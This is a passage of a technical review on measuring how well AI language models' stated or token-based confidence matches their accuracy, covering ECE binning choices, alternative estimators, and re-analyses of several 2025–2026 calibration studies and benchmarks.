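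Roelofs and colleagues also tested whether bias leads to bad decisions. For each of the ten classifiers, they used ECE to choose among three ways of correcting its confidences, and compared that choice with the one indicated by the fitted curves. Standard ECE gave the same choice as the curves for three classifiers, about as many as random choice would. Their "sweep" version, described below, did so for seven, including those three, so its advantage comes from four classifiers. The fitted curves are also only estimates, since nobody knows the true calibration error of the real classifiers.

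Luck inflates ECE in small tests of language models too, because the effect follows from counting right and wrong answers. The sizes of the biases may not carry over, because they depend on the distribution of confidences. Roelofs and colleagues found that even among image classifiers, the set of pictures affected the curves more than the network did. Every accuracy curve they fitted also rises with confidence, but a language model that states its confidence may be right less often at 0.65 than at 0.55, like the model in the invented example. It may also use only a handful of confidence values.

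### Subtracting the effect of luck

One repair, which comes from meteorology, estimates how much luck adds to each bin and subtracts it. For a bin with $m$ answers, mean confidence $\text{conf}$ and accuracy $\text{acc}$, the debiased squared gap is

$$(\text{conf}-\text{acc})^2 - \frac{\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})}{m-1}$$

The subtracted term estimates the variance of the bin's accuracy. The evaluator averages the results, weighting each bin by its number of answers, as in ECE. For the 20 answers in ten equal-width bins, the average squared gap is 0.057 and the average correction is 0.073, so the debiased score is −0.016. Because an error can't be negative, evaluators usually report this as 0. This agrees with the earlier check, which found that luck could explain most of the score.

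The example also shows that the correction is crude in small bins. All four answers at 0.85 are correct, so the estimated variance there is 0, even though chance could have affected the result.

To estimate the squared calibration error with a given relative accuracy, an evaluator needs more answers as the number of bins grows. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of answers needed grows in proportion to the number of bins without debiasing, but only in proportion to its square root with debiasing. For ordinary ECE, they offer a correction that worked well in experiments but has no such guarantee. Debiasing doesn't correct for cancellation within bins, so the evaluator still has to assume that the bins are narrow enough that little cancellation occurs.

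### Letting the data choose the bins

The sweep proposed by Roelofs and colleagues chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then goes back to the last number of bins that had no fall. The idea is that real accuracy should rise with confidence, so a fall suggests that the bins have become so small that their measured accuracy is mostly due to chance.

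Roelofs and colleagues defend this assumption with an argument about classifiers trained by maximum likelihood, which rewards giving a high probability to the right class. The argument does not obviously extend to a confidence that a language model states in words.

Ties can also change the sweep's result. With the 20 answers in two bins of ten, the bins have accuracies of 0.5 and 0.8, so the sweep continues. With four bins, the answers pass the test if the tied ones are in the order that gave the lowest ECE, and fail if they are in the order that gave the highest.

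In the simulations, the sweep was the least biased score for realistic, miscalibrated models, while debiasing with equal-mass bins was better for perfectly calibrated ones. Both did better than standard ECE, but to choose between them, an evaluator has to guess how well calibrated the model is, which is what the evaluator is trying to measure.

### Smoothing

A bin counts every answer inside it equally and ignores every answer just outside. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, use a bell curve instead, so that an answer's influence fades gradually with distance:

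$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Bigl|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\Bigr|\,dt$$

The term $y_i - c_i$ is the outcome minus the confidence for answer $i$. The kernel $K_\sigma(t,c_i)$ is the height at $t$ of a bell curve centred on $c_i$, with any part below 0 or above 1 folded back inside that range. The curve's width, $\sigma$, corresponds to the bin width. A wider curve lets more positive and negative differences cancel, which lowers the score. Błasiok and Nakkiran set $\sigma$ to the one width that equals the score it produces, so the evaluator has no setting to adjust.

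This gives a score of about 0.06 for the two-question example with confidences of 0.49 and 0.51, where binned ECE was 0 or 0.49. It gives about 0.14 for the 20 invented answers.

The method tracks the distance from calibration rather than estimating the true calibration error, so it needs no assumption about how accuracy changes with confidence. This distance is the smallest average change to the confidences that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the two-question example it is only 0.01, because moving both confidences back to 0.5 is enough. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that their score always lies between half this distance and twice its square root. That range is wide when the distance is small. For a distance of 0.01, the score could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.2.

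The smoothing width matters a great deal. Roelofs and colleagues tested an earlier smoothing method that sets the width by a different rule. It had the least bias of any score for perfectly calibrated models and by far the most for realistic ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, draws smoothed reliability diagrams with a fixed width of 0.05. Readers need to know this setting, just as they need to know the number of bins.

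### Running totals and neighbouring answers

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid both bins and smoothing. They sort the answers by confidence and plot a running total of outcome minus confidence, divided by the number of answers. The line slopes down where the model is overconfident, slopes up where it is underconfident, and stays roughly flat where it is calibrated. Their two summary scores are the line's greatest distance from zero and the difference between its highest and lowest points.

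For the 20 answers, the total after each group of equal confidences is:

| Confidence | Outcomes minus confidences | Running total ÷ 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.4 | +0.020 |
| 0.55 | −0.1 | +0.015 |
| 0.65 | −1.6 | −0.065 |
| 0.85 | +0.6 | −0.035 |
| 0.95 | −1.6 | −0.115 |

The greatest distance from zero is 0.115 and the range is 0.135. A perfectly calibrated model with these confidences would have an average range of about 0.13, according to the large-sample formula from Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues. The formula is only rough for 20 answers, but its result also suggests that the errors could be due to chance.

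Chance also affects these scores less than it affects ECE. For the perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 0.8, the average range is about 0.045 with 200 answers and 0.014 with 2,000, compared with 0.087 and 0.028 for ECE with 15 bins. However, opposite errors that alternate along the confidence scale can cancel in the running total, so the scores can be small even when individual confidences are far off. With enough data, they still distinguish any miscalibrated model from a calibrated one. The method also assumes that all confidences are different and puts ties in random order, which can change the scores slightly. The table avoids this by using the total only at the end of each group.

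Chatterjee and Barber use the sorted list differently. They subtract each answer's confidence from its outcome, multiply the difference by the next answer's difference, and average the products. Two neighbours have nearly the same confidence, so they should share any miscalibration, which makes the product positive on average. The random variation in their outcomes is independent and averages out. The expected result never exceeds the true squared error and falls short by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of answers and $V$ is the total amount by which the gap between accuracy and confidence rises and falls along the scale. They assume that $V$ is small compared with $n$.

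### Fitting a classifier to the errors

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, treat measurement as a prediction problem. They fit a classifier to part of the test data to estimate how often answers at each level of confidence are correct. On the remaining answers, they use it only to predict whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at that level. Each answer's value is confidence minus outcome if the classifier predicts overconfidence, and outcome minus confidence if it predicts underconfidence. They average these values, then rotate the parts so that every answer is evaluated once.

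Suppose the classifier predicts overconfidence at 0.95. In the invented data, the six correct answers there count as −0.05 each and the two wrong ones as 0.95 each, for an average of 0.20, which is also the gap ECE measures in that bin. If the classifier had predicted underconfidence, the average would have been −0.20. Predicting the wrong direction lowers the score on average, so its expected value cannot exceed the true calibration error. This holds for any classifier fitted and evaluated on separate answers, but the score is close to the true error only if the classifier usually predicts the right direction.

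Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers, using artificial outcomes so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same answers overestimated ordinary calibration error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%. V-ECE with a simple fitted curve was the most accurate. The default version, which uses a more flexible classifier, was statistically tied with ECE in 15 equal-mass bins. The estimators that reuse the same answers were better than V-ECE at ranking the models on each dataset by calibration.

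The study used tabular data rather than text, and many of the classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012. Its artificial outcomes came from a fitted model, which may not reproduce real patterns of miscalibration. Still, the study suggests that evaluators who switch from equal-width to equal-mass bins get much of the benefit of more elaborate methods, at least when few predictions have the same confidence.

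### Confidence intervals

All of these methods give a single number, which can vary widely by chance when the test is small. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) derives how a debiased estimate of the squared error varies from test to test. This variation differs between calibrated and miscalibrated models, and the paper's confidence interval accounts for both cases. If the interval includes zero, the data do not distinguish the model from a calibrated one, but this does not prove the model is calibrated, because a small enough test will give such an interval for almost any model.

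The interval is valid for large tests if accuracy changes smoothly with confidence and the number of bins grows at a suitable rate with the size of the test. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which redraws answers from the test at random and recomputes the score each time. Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially for well-calibrated models, whose calibration error is small.

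### When confidence takes only a few values

Most of these difficulties come from confidences that almost never repeat. If a model states only multiples of 10%, the evaluator can give each value its own bin. Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend this over their own method in such cases, citing Finnish rain forecasts issued in steps of 10%. Different confidences then never share a bin, so their errors can't cancel, and the impossibility result does not apply because the confidences don't fill an interval.

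Luck still affects the score, and its effect can be considerable for confidence values that the model seldom uses. In the invented data, ten equal-width bins give each stated confidence its own bin, but a score of 0.215 was still weak evidence of miscalibration. The evaluator can subtract the effect of luck by debiasing and reduce it by asking more questions. Neither method requires assumptions about how accuracy changes between one stated value and the next, so verbalized confidence in round numbers is easier to evaluate than token probabilities, which can take almost any value.

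## Language model scores recomputed with different bins

Language models' stated confidence scores are hard to bin because the models use very few distinct values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The models had to rate their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100, but each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 permitted values. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions, and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, which it used on 42% of the questions, and it was right on 85% of those.

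The models still gave mostly round numbers when the scale had unusual limits. On a scale from 3 to 38, seven of the 36 permitted values are multiples of five, but these made up 58% to 68% of responses, depending on the model. In some models, up to 21% of responses were well outside the limits. Dai and Wang suspect that the models favour round numbers because such numbers are common in training text. In two models whose token probabilities they could inspect, multiples of five received over 90% of the probability on the standard scale.

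Most equal-width bins are therefore empty or nearly so, and the score depends on which round numbers happen to share a bin. If boundary values go in the lower bin, the high confidences fall like this:

| Equal-width bins | Round values that share a bin, from 75 to 100 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 75 with 80, 85 with 90, 95 with 100 |
| 15 | 75 with 80, 95 with 100 |
| 20 | None |

### More bins, or a different kind

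Dai and Wang recomputed GPT-5.2's ECE on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The ECE was 0.082 with 10 equal-width bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. Dai and Wang describe the difference between 10 and 20 bins as about 13%, but by these figures the increase is 24%. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the ECE rose from 0.115 to 0.145.

Going from 10 bins to 20 cuts every bin in half, so the score can only rise or stay the same. The score can fall when going from 10 bins to 15, because the boundaries move.

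The main purpose of the study was to compare confidence scales, and here the kind of bin mattered more than the number. Both models had a lower ECE when they rated their confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, whether there were 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bins. With 10 equal-mass bins, the advantage almost disappeared:

| Model | Scale | 10 equal-width bins | 10 equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|---|
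| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

GPT-5.2's ECE gain from the shorter scale falls from 0.028 to 0.003 when the bins change. Dai and Wang also find that the shorter scale improves discrimination, which doesn't depend on ECE bins. But an evaluator who had only the ECE figures would recommend the shorter scale based on the original bins and see little reason to based on the new ones.

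### The text-annotation study

The largest changes come from *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), which tested how well models label text for social scientists. It used 18 classification tasks, such as identifying the stance of a tweet, the ideology of a news article or the empathy in a reply to someone seeking support. Each task had at most 500 items, for a total of 7,977. Ibrahim and Zaki set aside three tasks as a pilot and reported each model's median ECE over the other 15.

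Nineteen language models chose a label and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Ibrahim and Zaki compared them with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that takes a list of options and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. They had predicted that Jev would be better calibrated than all 19. With 15 equal-width bins, their main measure, it beat 16 of them and lost to three Claude models. They then recomputed the scores from the same answers:

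| Model | 10 equal-width | 15 equal-width | 20 equal-width | 15 equal-mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.055 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.089 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.070 | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.123 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.063 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.156 |
| Jev | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.160 | 0.154 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.198 | 0.269 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

With any number of equal-width bins, Sonnet 5's error is about half of Jev's or less. With equal-mass bins, their errors are about the same, and Sonnet 5 falls from third to sixth among the 22 models in the main comparison. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 still rank ahead of Jev, so the prediction fails under every binning. Ibrahim and Zaki's description of the order as stable is fair for most of the models, but not for Sonnet 5 or for DeepSeek V3.2, which falls behind four models it had beaten.

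GPT-5.6 Terra's score doesn't change, as happens when a model is overconfident in every bin. Binning matters most for well-calibrated models, which evaluators most want to rank, because their small gaps between confidence and accuracy can easily fall on either side of zero.

### Did ties cause the change?

Ibrahim and Zaki interpret the rise in the Claude models' scores as evidence that equal-width bins had understated the calibration error of models that state their confidence in a few round numbers. But equal-mass bins may instead have overstated it, by splitting answers with the same confidence into different bins.

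Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives all 500 answers on a task a confidence of 0.75. If all the answers go in a single bin, the average ECE due to chance is about 0.015. If the calculation splits the tied answers randomly among 15 equal-mass bins, with about 33 in each, the average rises to about 0.060. The effect could be larger if the calculation keeps ties in file order and the file groups similar items, because some bins would then hold mostly hard items and others mostly easy ones.

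Sonnet 5's ECE was 0.075 with 20 equal-width bins and 0.156 with equal-mass bins. If a model stated only multiples of five, the 20 equal-width bins would give almost every value its own bin. That would produce the highest ECE possible without putting answers with the same stated confidence in different bins, because combining values in a wider bin can only let their errors cancel. So either the equal-mass calculation split answers with the same stated confidence, or Sonnet 5 often stated values between the multiples of five, such as 72 and 78, and errors at different values cancelled within the equal-width bins.

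The description of the equal-mass check gives no rule for ties, so readers can't tell from the table which explanation is right. Jev's score barely changed, which fits both explanations because its probabilities take many different values and seldom tie. Sonnet 5's loss of its lead is therefore weak evidence that it is no better calibrated than Jev. Ibrahim and Zaki have released their records of every response, so anyone could test which explanation is right by giving each stated value its own bin.

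Dai and Wang's scores instead fell when they changed to equal-mass bins, although their models also tended to give round numbers. Equal-mass bins can raise or lower the score, as the 20 invented answers showed, so an evaluator cannot treat them as the stricter or the more lenient choice for verbalized confidence.

DeepSeek V3.2 declined to estimate on 55% of the items by giving a negative number, and Ibrahim and Zaki left those items out of its calibration score. That leaves only about 15 answers per equal-mass bin in a typical 500-item task, so chance can raise the score more.

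Apart from the choice of bins, even Opus 5's lead over Jev is somewhat uncertain because each model's median is taken over only 15 tasks. With 15 equal-width bins, the 95% interval for the median runs from 0.046 to 0.137 for Opus 5 and from 0.108 to 0.233 for Jev, so the intervals overlap.

### Rankings that hold

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, ranked three sets of confidences from one model and got the same order under five binning rules. The model was Laya, a small open model that, like Jev, gives a probability to each option in a list. Another language model had written and labelled the 1,065 test items, which included customer-support requests and reports of hardware faults. The first set was Laya's original confidences. The second was corrected by temperature scaling, with a separate constant for each type of question. The third was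 corrected by isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with an observed accuracy without reversing the order of any two confidences.

| Binning rule | Original | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-width | 0.133 | 0.096 | 0.065 |
| 10 equal-width | 0.143 | 0.108 | 0.073 |
| 15 equal-width | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.085 |
| 20 equal-width | 0.156 | 0.116 | 0.090 |
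| 10 equal-mass | 0.141 | 0.105 | 0.091 |

Changing the binning rule changes every score but never the order. Both corrections clearly improve on the original confidences, but which correction is better is much less certain than the table suggests. Khan and Misri fitted each correction on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every item. All five rows of the table come from a single division of the data, so their agreement doesn't show that the order would hold under a different division. When Khan and Misri repeated the procedure with ten different random divisions, isotonic regression averaged 0.074 and temperature scaling 0.078, the reverse of the order in the table.

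Khan and Misri's choice of how to pool the questions also affected the scores more than their choice of bins. The scores in the table are averages over four types of question, each with its own ECE. When all 1,065 questions are pooled in a single calculation, the original confidences have an ECE of 0.073, about half the 0.143 in the table. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five, and these errors partly cancelled in the single calculation. Separate scores avoid this but rest on fewer answers. One type had only 25 questions and an ECE of 0.154, but a perfectly calibrated model could score up to about 0.195 on them by chance.

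A large difference in ECE between two methods is less likely to depend on the choice of bins. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, estimated how likely it was that an AI agent had completed its task. Their method breaks the claim of success into smaller claims, asks a language model for the probability of each and multiplies the results. They used ten equal-mass bins. On a set of office workflows, their method had an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.46 for a prompt that told the same model to reason in a similar way but give a single figure. That prompt produced confidences above 90% for most attempts, although the agents succeeded only 39% of the time. Nearly all of the error is overconfidence, so no choice of bins could make it cancel out. The Brier score, which needs no bins, was also lower for their method, at 0.24 against 0.44.

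King and colleagues also compared their method with one based on the token probabilities of a second model. On a set of software bugs, the expected calibration errors were 0.09 and 0.10. Each of three agent models had about 300 attempts, or 30 per bin. With so few per bin, a perfectly calibrated method with confidences near 0.7 would average about 0.07 by chance, so a difference of 0.01 is too small to rank the two methods on calibration.

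The same distinction applies to *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compared calibration across languages using multiple-choice questions and ten bins. LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in 14 other languages. That gap of 18.5 percentage points is more than twice the largest change in the recomputed scores above, 8.1 points for Sonnet 5. The gap for Qwen3 was only 1.6 points, and Olmo3 was better calibrated outside English by 1.4 points. Differences that small could depend on the bins, though the risk is lower than for verbalized confidence because the paper used the probabilities of the answer options, which seldom tie.

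### Comparing published scores

These five studies show how much the conventions vary, even among recent papers on language models:

| Study | Confidence | Bins for the main score | Combined over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and Zaki | Verbalized, or returned by a decision model | 15 equal-width | Median of 15 tasks |
| Dai and Wang | Verbalized | 10 equal-width | Mean of three datasets |
| Khan and Misri | Option probabilities | 10 equal-width | Mean of four question types |
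| King and colleagues | Product of verbalized estimates | 10 equal-mass | Mean of three agent models |
| Zhou and colleagues | Option probabilities | 10 | Mean of 14 languages, with English separate |

Dai and Wang give GPT-5.2 an average ECE of 0.08, and Ibrahim and Zaki give Claude Opus 5 a median of 0.066. These figures don't establish that Opus 5 is better calibrated, because they come from different questions and the difference of 0.014 is smaller than the change in GPT-5.2's MMLU score between 10 and 20 bins. Scores from a single study are easier to compare because the questions and bins are the same, but the bins can still favour one model if it states its confidence in round numbers and another does not.

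In the studies that recomputed their scores, using a different number of equal-width bins changed a score by at most 0.030, and switching from equal-width to equal-mass bins changed it by up to 0.081. As a rough guide, a gap between two models needs checking if it is smaller than these changes, because different bins could close or reverse it. The risk is greater if one model has many tied confidences or if each bin holds only a few dozen answers. When one model is overconfident throughout and the other is not, different bins are unlikely to change which one appears better calibrated.

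An evaluator of verbalized confidence who gives each stated value its own bin, as Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend, can also publish the number of answers and the accuracy for each value. If a model uses 20 values, a table of these figures has 20 rows, and readers can use it to compute ECE with any bins that keep answers with the same stated confidence together.

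## When a lower calibration error does not mean better self-knowledge

Even if an evaluator gave every stated confidence value its own bin and asked enough questions to make the effect of chance negligible, one model could have a lower ECE than another without being better at telling what it knows. It might just be right more often, or it might state nearly the same confidence for every question.

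### Higher accuracy can lower the score

Imagine two models that claim 90% confidence in every answer. One is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, so their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.10. Neither model's confidence says anything about which answers are right. A model that always states confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$ gets

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|$$

While the model is overconfident, each extra point of accuracy lowers its ECE by one point, but if it is underconfident, extra accuracy raises its ECE.

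Higher accuracy alone can also lower ECE when confidence varies. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models are equally confident when right, equally confident when wrong, and overconfident in every bin, the more accurate one never has the higher ECE. For example, if both models average 0.95 confidence on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, the one with 50% accuracy has an ECE of 0.40 and the one with 70% accuracy has an ECE of 0.22.

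Yang and colleagues then looked for this effect in eight pairs of open models. Three pairs differed in size, such as the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. In the other five, the same model did more or less reasoning before it answered. The questions came from two datasets of factual knowledge (FreshQA and TriviaQA) and three of reasoning (GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro). Over the 40 combinations of pair and dataset, the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE had a correlation of −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45), so larger gains in accuracy tended to come with larger reductions in ECE.

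That correlation has an innocent explanation too, since a stronger model might really be better calibrated. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues compared the models again in three ways that control for accuracy:

- They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. A median of 78% of the questions remained.
- They kept all the questions but reweighted the more accurate model's answers to match the other model's accuracy. To go from 80% to 60%, each right answer counts as 0.75 of an answer and each wrong one as two.
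- They had both models state their confidence in the same pool of answers, which contained the answers of both.

The table shows the ECE of verbalized confidence for the two Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA. The smaller model answered 41% of the questions correctly, and the larger answered 72%.

| Comparison | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, no matching | 0.328 | 0.206 |
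| Questions with the same outcome | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Reweighted answers | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Shared pool of answers | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model clearly does better than the smaller one, but this advantage disappears when the outcomes match. With reweighting, the larger model does clearly worse. When both models judge the same answers, the larger model still does better.

The share of comparisons in which the better calibrated model changed ranged from 0% to 65%, depending on the type of pair, the source of the confidence and the kind of matching. The 65% came from comparing reasoning modes on a shared pool, with agreement between sampled answers as the confidence. Across ECE and the Brier score, 265 of 720 comparisons reversed, but only 122 of those reversals held up in at least 95% of the trials when Yang and colleagues redrew the questions at random. Reversals were generally much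 rarer when the two models' accuracies were within ten percentage points.

### What matching can distort

Changing the mix of right and wrong answers also changes calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gives half its answers with confidence 0.9 and half with 0.7 has an accuracy of 80%. If we reweight its answers to bring accuracy down to 60%, the share of right answers becomes 77% at 0.9 and 47% at 0.7, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.19. A weaker model with a real ECE of 0.10 would then look better calibrated than this one.

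The reweighting assumes that if a model got more questions wrong, its confidence in its right answers and its confidence in its wrong answers would both stay the same. Yang and colleagues state this assumption. But a model that knows its limits should become less confident as the questions get harder, so the assumption is least plausible for the models an evaluator most wants to identify.

Keeping only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong causes a different distortion. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models answer a set of similar questions, one always with confidence 0.8 and the other always with confidence 0.6, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 48% of the questions and both are wrong on 8%. Each model is therefore right on 86% of the questions kept, which gives them ECEs of 0.06 and 0.26. The less accurate model has the higher ECE in this example,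 but the more accurate model would have it if both usually got the questions wrong.

Using a shared pool of answers avoids selecting questions by outcome, but it tests a different skill from self-knowledge. Half of the answers each model rates came from another model, whereas a user wants to know how far to trust a model's confidence in its own answer.

The reversals are good evidence that a ranking by ECE depends partly on accuracy, but much weaker evidence that the matched ranking is the right one.

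Many users don't need to know whether a lower ECE comes from better self-knowledge or just more knowledge. If they ask the larger Qwen model questions like those in TriviaQA, its stated confidence will match its accuracy better than the smaller model's does, whatever the cause. The cause matters when the questions change. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 85% of the time has an ECE of 0.05, but on harder questions where it is right half the time, its ECE would be 0.40. The cause also matters to a researcher who wants to claim that larger models, or models that reason for longer, are better judges of their own answers, because ECE alone can't support that claim.

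### Stating the average every time

A model gets a perfect ECE if it gives every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy. If the imaginary model had given all 20 invented answers a confidence of 0.65, its ECE would have fallen from 0.215 (using ten equal-width bins) to 0. But its AUROC would also have fallen, from 0.68 to 0.50, which means its confidence would be no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

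A model doesn't have to repeat the same number for this to happen. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, point out that when a model's confidences collapse into a narrow range, ECE mostly reflects its overall accuracy. If the range is close to that accuracy, ECE is low even though the confidences are useless for filtering out bad answers. They saw this collapse in many instruction-tuned models, which put nearly all of their token probability on one option in multiple-choice questions, whether or not it was right.

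Unlike ECE, the Brier score penalizes uninformative confidence. It is 0.219 for the original confidences and 0.2275 for the constant. Lower is better, so the Brier score favors the original confidences, while ECE favors the constant. The difference in Brier score is small because the original confidences are informative but badly calibrated.

### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score into three parts. If every distinct confidence has its own group, the split is exact:

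$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers with confidence $c_k$, $a_k$ is their accuracy, and $\bar a$ is the accuracy over all $n$ answers.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. It is similar to ECE, and lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures discrimination by how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is greatest when the model gets half the questions right.

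| Confidences for the 20 answers | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0568 | 0.0650 | 0.2275 | 0.2193 |
| Always 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |

Poor calibration (the reliability term) adds 0.0568 to the Brier score of the original confidences, and resolution subtracts 0.0650. If the evaluator replaced each confidence with the accuracy of its group, the reliability term would fall to 0 and the Brier score to 0.1625.

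Chance inflates resolution, as it does ECE. If all five groups had the same true accuracy of 0.65, their measured resolution in a test of this size would still average 0.0455. The invented answers are therefore poor evidence of either discrimination or miscalibration.

### Three signals on the same questions

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports that ECE and resolution ranked three sources of confidence in opposite orders. Ghosh and colleagues tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. One source was verbalized confidence, for which the models chose among five labels from "certain" to "no idea". Another was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state before the model starts to answer, trained to predict whether its answers would vary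 from sample to sample. The last was agreement among ten sampled answers.

All three were available for 842 test questions, of which the models got 28% right:

| Source of confidence | ECE (15 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

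Verbalized confidence has about half the ECE of sampling agreement, but also half the resolution. Stating a confidence of 0.28 for every answer would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.202. Verbalized confidence improves on that Brier score by 0.031, and sampling agreement improves on it by 0.056.

The verbalized ECE of 0.037 measures confidence after calibration, which a user of these models would not see. Ghosh and colleagues first mapped the labels to probabilities, then calibrated the results for each combination of model and question set. In nine of the ten combinations behind the table, the calibrated confidence never exceeded 0.50. When they asked the models for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 87% of the replies were 90 or higher. Calibration had replaced severe overconfidence with confidence close to the average accuracy, which is an easy way to get a low ECE.

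Even the verbalized resolution of 0.032 may overstate how well the models know what they know. The 842 questions come from sets of very different difficulty, so a score that gave every question the average accuracy of its set would have some resolution when the sets are pooled. Ghosh and colleagues note that these differences in difficulty explain most of the agreement between the calibrated signals.

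All the models in this experiment came from one family, had at most 7 billion parameters and were usually wrong on the matched questions, so the exact ratio between the signals may not hold elsewhere.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested much stronger models and used the Brier score as their main measure. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that the answers could not end up in training data. A quarter of the questions require spatial reasoning, a quarter exact arithmetic, and a quarter the recall of a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models from 2025 and early 2026 answered every question three times, each time giving a probability that they were right.

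Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than the random baseline of 0.1875, which is the expected score of someone who guesses at random among the four options and always states 25% confidence.

That baseline is a strange one for models that are right most of the time, because the uncertainty term differs. A model with 67% accuracy that always states 67% would score 0.22, which is worse than 0.1875 even though it is perfectly calibrated and knows far more than the guesser. It is more revealing to compare each model with a constant confidence equal to its own accuracy:

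| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
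| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, two of the five models below the paper's baseline (Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) have confidence that is better than a constant. Of the two leaders, Claude Opus 4.6 beats its constant by 0.079, while Gemini 3.1 Pro beats its own by only 0.040. Gemini matches Claude's Brier score largely because it answers more questions correctly, so the accuracy problem affects the Brier score as well as ECE.

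The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, beats the constant by 0.103, a larger margin than any of the models achieves. However, one volunteer is too small a sample to represent people in general.

On the unknowable questions, many models stated about 25% confidence, as they should when guessing among four options, but the better ones were right much more often than that. They count as underconfident, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues regard as preferable to overconfidence. However, the wrong options may have hinted at the right answer, in which case the questions were partly guessable and the models' stated confidence didn't reflect the hint.

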